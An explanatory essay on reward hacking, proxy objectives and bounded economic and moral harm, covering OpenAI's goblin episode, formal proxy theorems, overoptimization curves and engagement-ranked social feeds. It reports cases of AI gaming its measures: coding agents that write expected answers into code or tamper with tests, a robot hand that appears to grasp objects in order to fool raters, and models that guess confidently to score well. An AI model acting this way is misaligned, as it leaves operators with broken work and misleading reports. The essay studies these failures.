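# Reward hacking and misalignment in deployed AI: economic and moral harm short of catastrophe

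## Proxy objectives, reward hacking and bounded harm

Developers of AI systems can rarely measure what they want, such as helpful advice or sound software, so they pick something they can count, like user ratings or passed tests, and train or tune the system to raise it. This stand-in for the real goal is called a proxy objective. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way that the designers did not intend and would reject. Systems built around proxies now rank news feeds, answer medical and legal questions, write code and set prices. When these systems raise the proxy without serving the real goal, people can lose money, time, health or fair treatment, even though society as a whole is in no danger.

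One well-documented case did almost no harm, which makes the mechanism easy to see. In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI investigated complaints that its chatbot ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming. With GPT-5.4 the references returned in larger numbers, and this time staff could trace them. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. By those figures, an average Nerdy reply mentioned goblins nearly eighty times as often as an average reply in other styles.

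The cause lay in how OpenAI trains its models. The company says it usually takes a base model, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources (quoted in Willison, 2025). Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score, called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains points as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses points if it breaks the mug. People cannot score every chatbot reply by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements and use its predictions as scores.

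OpenAI had set up a reward of this sort to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff compared pairs of outputs for the same task, one with creature words and one without. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to favour the output with creature words. OpenAI wanted playfulness, and mentioning a creature such as a goblin was an easy way for the model to score as playful.

The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy replies. OpenAI had applied the reward only to those replies, yet during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which some high-scoring replies contained the tic, staff reused model-written replies as examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learned the tic as ordinary style. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.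 This is good circumstantial evidence, but OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the mentions disappeared.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company also added a written instruction to its coding agent, Codex. The instruction appeared twice and, as quoted in Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, barred Codex from discussing "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were plainly relevant.

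Researchers knew the pattern long before chatbots. The standard example comes from OpenAI. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the goal is to finish first, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. Instead, the agent steered into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

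Nothing had malfunctioned. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same reward would probably not have produced the circling if the game's designers had placed the targets a little differently or left out the lagoon. Finding the problem therefore required knowing the course as well as the reward formula. For a product in use, the equivalent of the course is its users, their files and the market around them, which the developer knows far less well than a video game.

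Clark and Amodei suggested human feedback as one remedy, but human approval is a proxy too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

### What counts as a case

Plenty of AI failures have nothing to do with proxies. To count as harm from a proxy objective, a case has to meet three conditions:

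- A score selects the system's behaviour, either during training or at the moment of use.
- The score departs from a goal that someone has stated, whether that is the developer, the user or the law.
- Somebody is worse off because of that gap.

The goblin and boat examples meet the first two conditions but not the last, because they caused no harm beyond some irritation. They help explain the mechanism but should not be counted as damage.

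Selection by a score also happens outside reinforcement learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites models trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia, the models picked up on which hospital a scan came from. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A feed that shows the post with the most predicted clicks also selects by a score, even without further training.

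The conditions leave out what the system "knew". NIST, the US standards agency, similarly says in a 2025 note on cheating in AI evaluations that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, instead define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, though they use "knowing" very broadly. For products already on sale, it works better to define misalignment more loosely, as system behaviour that departs from what a named party wants or is owed.

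Deliberate misuse and plain error are not reward hacking. If a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure, an example from Shah and colleagues, the harm comes from the hacker's aim. They also give an example of error, in which an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The same damage would be a result of reward hacking if the operator had scored the agent on power delivered, with no penalty for wear, and the agent had learned to overload lines.

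Lack of skill is harder to separate from reward hacking. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe a man who tells his phone's assistant to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. It calls his boss instead of his brother, who is listed as "Jonathan" in his contacts. They treat this as an alignment failure because the man's intention was not correctly conveyed to the assistant. But the assistant did not earn a higher score by making the wrong call, and better language understanding would fix the error. Greater skill does not reliably fix reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss.

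Confident false answers are a borderline case of reward hacking. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace such answers to two stages of training.

In the early stage a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and some statistical error is unavoidable even if the text contains no mistakes. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

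Developers later use tests to compare and improve models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of guessing correctly, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better even when *p* is 1 in 365. If two models differ only in that one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher. These scores do depart from a stated goal, truthfulness. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls this a reward-hacking dynamic, because human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers and reward models learn that preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses these accounts alongside a mathematical result that no language model can be free of false answers across all inputs. If that result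 holds, better scoring can reduce false answers but not eliminate them.

Such answers do harm people. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) drew on a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, which then held about 712 court decisions worldwide on AI-invented material, some 90% of them from 2025. By October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, according to the vendor Vaquill. These counts establish that invented material burdens judges and opposing parties, but not why a given model invented a given citation. A false answer counts as a case of reward hacking where there is evidence that scoring discouraged "I don't know", and that evidence will usually be missing for a single invented citation.

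### Whose aim fails

People use the word "misaligned" both for a coding agent that fakes a test result and for a feed that keeps users scrolling, but the two cases are nearly opposite in who is harmed. The coding agent's operator wanted working software. Rogero reports that agents sometimes write the expected answers straight into the code or tamper with the tests, which leaves the operator with a passing result and a broken program. The feed's operator wanted engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, watch time and return visits, and got it. Any harm falls on the users, or on people who never opened the app.

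Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct from social alignment. Direct alignment means that a system serves its operator's goals, while social alignment also takes into account everyone else the system affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network, and political polarization rises. In one version, Mark is dismayed by the polarization. He gave the system too narrow a goal, so direct alignment has failed. In the other, he learns of the polarization and carries on, so social alignment has failed. The software and the polarization are the same in both versions, so an outside researcher would need evidence about Mark, such as what he decided once he knew, to tell which failure had occurred.

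This is why some writers reserve "reward hacking" for systems that defeat their operator. Krakovna and colleagues define the equivalent term, specification gaming, as satisfying the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. If attention was the intended outcome, the feed has gamed nothing. Even a generous survey such as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which runs from flattery and padded answers to rewritten tests, is mostly listing things that developers would rather their models did not do. (Mathematical definitions of a hackable reward exist too, but they are not needed to sort cases.)

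The narrow usage seems right to keep because it picks out an engineering fault and avoids describing a business model as a bug. It gets awkward when a company has more than one aim. For example, a firm may announce that its feed exists to serve users and then rank posts by engagement. The feed may be hacking its proxy if the announced aim is the standard, even though it works as intended under the revenue plan. "Misalignment" can cover both cases, provided the writer says whose aims the system is misaligned with.

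*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) focuses on the developer and the user, and on assistants that advance the developer's interests at the expense of people who rely on them. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users might suit a developer who wants return visits but fail a user who asks for advice.

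The distinction also affects who can be expected to fix the problem. OpenAI got rid of the goblins voluntarily because they were a nuisance to OpenAI. An operator who gains from the gap has no such motive. An externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it, usually persists until a law, a social norm or a change in the market makes the operator take account of it. Korinek and Balwit ask that someone weigh that harm, but they do not want every externality cut to zero, since a useful system may be worth some harm to others.

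### Bounded, economic and moral harm

Bounded harm is harm from which society as a whole can recover, though it may be irreversible for an individual. Harm "short of catastrophe" therefore includes individual deaths.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also ranks a single death below a disaster. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Serious incidents include those in which a person dies. An AI disaster disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. Bounded harm includes incidents and serious incidents, and arguably a local disaster if the wider society can absorb it.

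California's SB 53 (2025), a state law on the most powerful AI models, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident involving particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The single-incident rule matters for proxy objectives because these tend to do small amounts of damage in many places. Ten thousand unrelated losses of $200,000 would total $2 billion but would not meet the definition. The OECD paper, by contrast, allows for smaller incidents to add up to a serious one.

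Economic harm is a loss of resources: money, property, working time, earnings, the cost of medical care. Moral harm is a wrong such as deception, manipulation or unfair treatment, and it can occur even when nobody loses money. People disagree about what makes manipulation wrong and who is responsible when software does it. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Ted, who builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out race to make it fair. The program still makes biased decisions because it uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race in its biased training data. An applicant rejected for that reason has grounds for complaint even if she finds a better-paid job the following week.

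Economic harm can also occur without a moral wrong, as when an agent runs up a pointless computing bill for the company that deployed it. Often the two occur together, as when a sales system uses false claims to persuade a customer to buy something. The customer is deceived and loses money, and a refund compensates only for the lost money.

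## Why optimising a stand-in measure causes loss

Decades before AI chatbots, economists had a theory of this problem, in which a principal hires an agent to do work that the principal cannot fully observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extended the theory to jobs with several parts, only some of which can be measured. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

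In the model, the critics are right if the tasks compete for the same effort. A bonus for one task then draws effort away from the others as well as encouraging work in general, so the best bonus shrinks, sometimes to zero, as the competing tasks become harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can check whether a contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these, a fixed wage works better, because any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time. This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do some careful work without a bonus, up to a point.

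The best bonus for test scores is higher if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, because the two tasks then support each other. A partial measure therefore does the most damage when the measured and unmeasured work compete.

In the economist George Baker's 1992 model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom summarize it, the performance measure does not reflect when an action is useful and when it isn't. The agent therefore puts in effort at the wrong times, and the employer does best with weaker incentives than standard theory recommends. A simple case would be a mechanic who earns a fee for each part he replaces. He knows which parts are worn, but he also earns the fee for replacing one that isn't.

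Goodhart's law, the popular version of this idea, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin and the ideas to earlier work, including Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The law doesn't specify how large the loss will be or how soon it will occur.

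### A worked example

Suppose someone has ten hours to divide between measured work, *m*, and unmeasured work, *u*. The true value of the result is √m + √u, so each extra hour on either kind of work adds less than the hour before. The score counts only √m. The last column of the table replaces the square roots in the true value with natural logarithms.

| Hours on *m* | Hours on *u* | Score, √m | True value, √m + √u | True value, ln m + ln u |
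|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 | 3.18 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.16 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | falls without limit |

An even split is best under both formulas. Under the square-root formula, maximizing the score raises it by 41% and cuts true value by 29%. Moving the first hour from *u* to *m* raises the score by almost 10% and lowers true value by about half a percent. Moving the last hour raises the score by only 5% and accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total loss of true value.

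With logarithms, the loss has no limit. Every tenfold cut in *u* adds another 2.3 units of loss, while the score barely changes. The square root describes neglected work that people can do without, with some loss, while the logarithm describes work that is essential, like the brakes on a car, so no amount of *m* makes up for losing it.

Even a crude measure of *u* greatly reduces the loss. If the score is 3√m + √u, which gives *u* a third of its proper weight relative to *m*, the best-scoring split is nine hours for *m* and one for *u*, and the loss under the square-root formula drops from 29% to 11%. With the same weighting in the logarithmic version, the best-scoring split is 7.5 hours to 2.5, and the loss is only 0.29 units.

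### Formal results on proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimize with any search method. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies (ways of behaving) in the opposite order from the true reward.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen.

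That second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the attic and the kitchen earns a true reward of 2 and a proxy score of 1. A policy that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time averages 1.5 on both the true reward and the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for environments with finitely many states and actions. If a system can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, even within a narrow range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does or scores them all the same. For a finite list of distinct policies, other unhackable proxies always exist. Language models normally choose words by sampling from probabilities, so the stricter result is the relevant one.

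This standard is very strict, though, because a single pair of policies ranked in reverse makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely training is to find that pair. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition would call a dishwashing proxy hackable if some policy that scored low on it happened to solve climate change. They also warn that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the size of the loss in a world with limited resources and a list of attributes that people value. More of each attribute is better, and each has a lowest possible level. A machine raises a proxy that omits at least one attribute as far as it can. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level, because otherwise the machine could still raise the proxy by trading some of that attribute for more of one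 the proxy includes.

Their main theorem also requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. True value then eventually falls below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The logarithmic example above meets these conditions if the attributes are ln m and ln u, but the square-root example does not, because √u cannot go below zero.

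The loss therefore depends heavily on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the theorem doesn't show that true value falls when these attributes have high lower bounds, and that its condition excludes any scale of value with a worst point. Proxies can fail on such scales too, as the 29% loss illustrates. Neth's criticism seems right, and it makes the theorem a poor guide to bounded harm. It doesn't affect the simpler result that omitted attributes end at their minimum.

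Adding the missing attributes does not fully solve the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that include everything people care about but trade one thing against another at the wrong rate. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but still sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that if an outcome is bad for people but efficient (no attribute can rise without another falling), some proxy of this kind leads to it. They do not show that training is likely to produce such a proxy. In a related proof, they construct a bad proxy by adding a thin spike of high value at the worst possible state, which they concede is "not particularly natural".

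### The over-optimization curve

These theorems mostly concern the end result of optimization. In experiments published in 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens during optimization, using GPT-3-style models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They used 100,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train and check smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

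With both methods, true quality rose at first, reached a peak and then fell as optimization against the proxy went on. Gao and colleagues fitted this with two formulas:

- For best-of-*n* sampling, true quality = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, true quality = d(α − β log d).

Here *d* is the distance between the optimized model's outputs and the original model's, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The α term represents the gain from optimization, and the β term represents the growing damage. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, so a developer who optimizes for too long can lose the whole benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then found that it also held up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β.

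Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and optimization would then produce answers so long that the extra length no longer helped. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives much the same account of newer systems. Ordinary random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy is an answer's true quality plus ordinary independent noise, higher-scoring answers are still better on average, though by less than their scores suggest.

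Real raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. The experiment left out this important source of error because its judge was right by definition. Its models were also too weak to manipulate their evaluator. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve's reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements are treated as the truth. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality. To find where quality peaks in a real product, a developer needs some check on quality besides the proxy.

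### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

A March 2026 paper goes back to the multitask model to argue that reward hacking is not a bug that developers can patch. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, start from five axioms:

- The quality of a task has more than one dimension.
- Evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
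- The system has limited resources.
- Tools interact, so the number of dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools.

They derive from the first four that the system never puts more than the ideal effort into an unevaluated dimension and generally puts in less. Its work is therefore worth less than it would be under the ideal allocation.

Much of the result comes from an assumption outside the axioms. Wang and Huang suppose that the system acts as if it maximized a mixture of true value and score, in which only evaluated dimensions get extra weight. With fixed resources, underinvestment in the unevaluated dimensions follows almost immediately. They also assume that an evaluation covers some dimensions and omits others, and they count a single overall score as covering just one. But an overall score that equalled true value would omit nothing that matters. Their conclusion therefore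 holds for evaluators that omit something that matters, as most do, but not for every conceivable finite evaluator.

The second main claim is that adding tools reduces evaluation coverage. Connecting a new tool takes little work, but testing it alongside every existing tool takes more work each time, because ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If every pair matters, each tool and each pair is a dimension to check. A developer who can run five checks per tool would then cover 50 of 55 dimensions with ten tools, but only 500 of 5,050, or about 10%, with a hundred. Coverage falls towards zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang argue that budgets nearly always do. Their claim depends on this assumption and on the assumption that a fixed share of pairs matters. If most new pairs are harmless, or one check covers many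 of them, coverage can stay high.

In Wang and Huang's model, lower coverage can reduce the loss from hacking, so their further conclusion that hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls does not follow. Suppose every dimension has equal value and square-root returns, the score's weights match the true ones, and behaviour depends half on the score and half on true value. The result is then 5.7% short of the ideal when evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, but only 0.5% short when it covers 1%, because there is hardly any scored work for effort to move into. If behaviour depends entirely on the score, the same drop in coverage increases the shortfall from 42% to 90%. Coverage therefore predicts little unless we also know how strongly the score drives the system. Wang and Huang propose a sensible test, which is to give the same model more and more tools and measure its quality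 on dimensions that nobody scores. Coding agents trained to pass tests would be natural subjects.

### Better than no optimization

Wang and Huang measure loss against an ideal allocation that may not have been available to anyone. Someone deciding whether to use a product compares it with going without. In the square-root example, suppose a person working alone has only four hours and splits them evenly, for a true value of 2.83. A system that puts in ten hours and spends them all on *m* delivers 3.16. That is 29% less than the system could have achieved, but 12% more than the person would achieve alone. Anyone who would otherwise put in fewer than five hours is better off with the system.

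Wang and Huang conjecture that true value keeps rising with a system's capability until the system can degrade its own evaluation.

Some definitions of reward hacking include such a baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackable standard too restrictive and argues that a definition needs a threshold for true reward. The resulting test, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if maximizing it gives less true reward than the reference policy does. For a chatbot, the reference might be the model before tuning. This comparison is useful to a developer, but it can miss harm to people who would have been better off without the chatbot.

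Neth distinguishes loss relative to the ideal from loss relative to the status quo. He accepts that optimizing a proxy can improve on the status quo, but doubts that the gain will last if optimization continues. Maximizing a proxy will eventually do more harm than doing nothing if it omits some good that the status quo already contains, and if losing that good entirely would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. For example, a university department that already publishes significant papers could ruin its research by maximizing the number of publications. Most AI products enter lives and workplaces that already contain many unmeasured goods, so Neth's condition will often hold. However, Neth does not say how long the decline takes, and a product may do more good than harm for years before it leaves things worse than they were.

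### What keeps the loss bounded

Under the square-root formula, the loss stops growing when *u* reaches zero, but under the logarithm, something outside the formula has to stop the system before then, as several things can in practice.

One way to reduce the loss is to limit optimisation. Near the even split, the two formulas give almost the same small loss, and the difference between them matters only when *u* is close to zero. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping early. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers, which choose from among the best-scoring actions instead of always taking the best one. Such limits lower a developer's score, which is hard to accept when competitors are comparing scores.

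Limiting a system's authority limits the loss even when optimization is strong. If the system in the example may reassign only one of the five unmeasured hours, it can reduce true value by at most half a percent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the machine cannot alter the omitted attributes and the proxy correctly measures the value of the others, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. They add that protecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed is difficult.

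Users' ability to leave also limits the loss. If a user quits when true value falls below 4, a system that depends on keeping the user cannot go beyond nine hours to one, and the loss stays within 11%. This limit works only if users can see the loss and have somewhere else to go. It does not protect a job applicant scored by an employer's software, and it is weaker in feeds ranked by engagement, where the score rewards keeping people from leaving.

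Finally, people can notice the loss and change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who checks the machine at regular intervals and either switches it off or gives it a new proxy built from the attributes that matter most at that moment. They prove that this can produce steady improvement if the machine wastes no resources, changes the world only slightly between checks, and does not interfere with the corrections. If the machine might waste resources, the most the person can guarantee is zero gain, by switching it off at once.

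The person in the model sees the whole state of the world at each check, which no developer does. OpenAI could trace why its models kept mentioning goblins because users complained and the word was easy to count. If something that nobody records is lost gradually, users might not complain, and the developer would keep using the old proxy.

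## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media companies have far more posts than anyone will read, so they use software to decide which ones to show first. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), this software ranks posts mostly by how much engagement it predicts they will produce.

### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

When a user opens the app, the software gathers a set of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. Models trained on past behaviour then estimate the probability that this user will like each post, comment on it or share it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, *w*, that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

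score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(comment) + *w*₃ × P(share)

Real formulas have more terms. The post with the highest score goes first. Suppose two posts are competing for that place, with these made-up probabilities:

| | Friend's holiday photo | Angry political post |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| P(comment) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| P(share) | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Score if all weights are 1 | 0.115 | 0.110 |
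| Score if comments and shares have weight 5 | 0.175 | 0.390 |

With equal weights, the photo scores slightly higher than the political post. If the company makes comments and shares count five times as much as likes, the political post scores more than twice as high as the photo. The formula doesn't account for whether a comment was friendly or angry, or whether the user would rather not have seen the post.

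Finally, the company records what the user did and trains the models on it. These records depend partly on the order in which the software showed the posts. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people lists of ten news items in random order. Moving an item up one place made a click about 9% more likely, which compounds to make a click roughly twice as likely at the top of the list as at the bottom. A post that the software places high will therefore collect extra clicks because of its position. Unless the company corrects for this, the models will treat those clicks as interest and place similar posts high next time.

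### Facebook's 2018 change

In 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed weights in much the same way as in the table. The change, called "meaningful social interactions", gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions with strangers, with small pages or in groups of people who were not friends. D'Ignazi and colleagues interpret this as increasing both the reward for active engagement and the degree of personalization.

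Each new weight looks reasonable on its own, since a friend's comment is plausibly worth more to a user than a stranger's like. But an argument between friends also produces many comments. D'Ignazi and colleagues think the change could have increased activity while making extreme content more visible. They base this on their own model and an earlier analysis of news engagement on Facebook, and did not test Facebook's actual formula.

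Facebook's internal findings have become public mostly through leaks and lawsuits. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially those of girls (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, testified in August 2026 about internal surveys he had worked on, which asked how often users came across bullying, self-harm and violence (OPB, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, 2026). Stray and colleagues cite a leaked document describing a different signal that Meta has used to rank comments, approval from groups of people who usually disagree.

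None of this isolates the effect of the 2018 weights. That would require comparing users who received the new ranking with similar users who did not.

### Clicks and stated preferences

Engagement is an imperfect proxy for what people value, because they also click on things they don't value. Smitha Milli and colleagues examined this on Twitter in a 2025 paper on engagement and user satisfaction. According to a summary by Stray and colleagues, who call such observational evidence suggestive, users felt angry or sad when they viewed the political tweets the algorithm recommended. An angry reader may still think a tweet was worth reading, but a formula that counts only replies and shares cannot distinguish that reader from one who regrets opening the app.

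Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked young Americans about this gap. Participants wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the ratings company NewsGuard considers unreliable. The researchers then asked each participant to put together a feed for an imaginary person, and participants balanced accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance. They judged these feeds more satisfying than one built to maximize engagement, and the feeds also drew on more reliable sources.

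The final sample had only 20 people, aged 19 to 24. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had noticed a conflict between what they wanted and what they did, so they excluded four survey-takers who showed no gap. The study therefore illustrates the gap without measuring how common it is. (Whether a person's clicks or their stated wishes are the better guide to their interests is a philosophical dispute of its own.)

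One remedy is to ask users what they think of posts and train the ranking on their answers, but Kim and colleagues point out that nobody can rate every post they see, and that answers about a few posts are hard to generalize to the rest.

### What rises in the ranking

Another argument against engagement ranking is that it promotes divisive material. Several studies have found that sensational, moralizing and hostile posts attract more engagement, and a field experiment cited by Stray and colleagues provided causal evidence that toxicity increases engagement. Ranking by engagement should therefore move such posts up.

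D'Ignazi and colleagues built a small news site to observe this. Participants gave their position on gender policies, vaccination, immigration or climate change, and then saw ten headlines about a single event from outlets across the political spectrum. They had to click on exactly one, then say whether they would like or share the article on social media. In the first experiment, the 432 participants mentioned above favoured news from their own side. Those with extreme views said they would like or share the article about half the time, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

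In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed as earlier participants clicked. There were two ways of ranking:

- In the neutral version, each click added one point to an article, and everyone saw the same list.
- In the engagement version, a click followed by a like or share added 101 points. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants each had a separate list, which depended only on their own group's choices.

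Under the engagement version, clicks on extreme articles from a participant's own side rose by about 20% on both the left and the right, while clicks on centrist articles fell by roughly 15–20%. Centrist participants' clicks did not change significantly. Extreme-right articles averaged position 7.7 out of ten in the shared list, but 3.2 in the list for right-leaning participants. The people with the strongest views liked and shared the most, which moved their preferred articles up the list. More moderate people on the same side then clicked on the articles they saw first.

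The experiment demonstrates the feedback loop, but the size of the effect could be quite different on a real platform. A reward of 100 extra points is an extreme setting. The experiment also changed personalization and the engagement reward together, and personalization had the stronger effect in the team's simulations. Each combination of topic and ranking had only three independent lists. The main differences remained significant when the researchers grouped neighbouring clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but three lists are too few for a test that treats each list as one observation. The experiment measured clicks, so we can't tell from it whether anyone's opinions changed.

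In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, for 24 days from election day in November 2024. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 invented personas, each with a set political outlook. It decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

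Each account browsed both X's algorithmic "For You" feed and its "Following" feed, which shows the newest posts first. The algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarizing and political posts. It also amplified right-leaning posts, including for left-leaning accounts, but did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts. Because the accounts were artificial, the audit did not measure how people would have reacted. It also does not show that engagement weights caused the difference, since the two feeds can draw on different candidate posts and X may rank on other signals too.

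### Effects on political attitudes

The largest collaboration between researchers and a platform mostly failed to find that a more divisive feed makes people more hostile. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram users in which they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. D'Ignazi and colleagues note that these changes strongly affected what people saw and how they engaged with it, but Stray and colleagues report null effects on polarization and other political attitudes. A 2026 study that switched X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds had mixed results for political opinions and found no change in hostility between parties.

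In later experiments, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank posts on X for ten days based on whether they expressed partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes. Showing people fewer of these posts improved their feelings about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more had the opposite effect.

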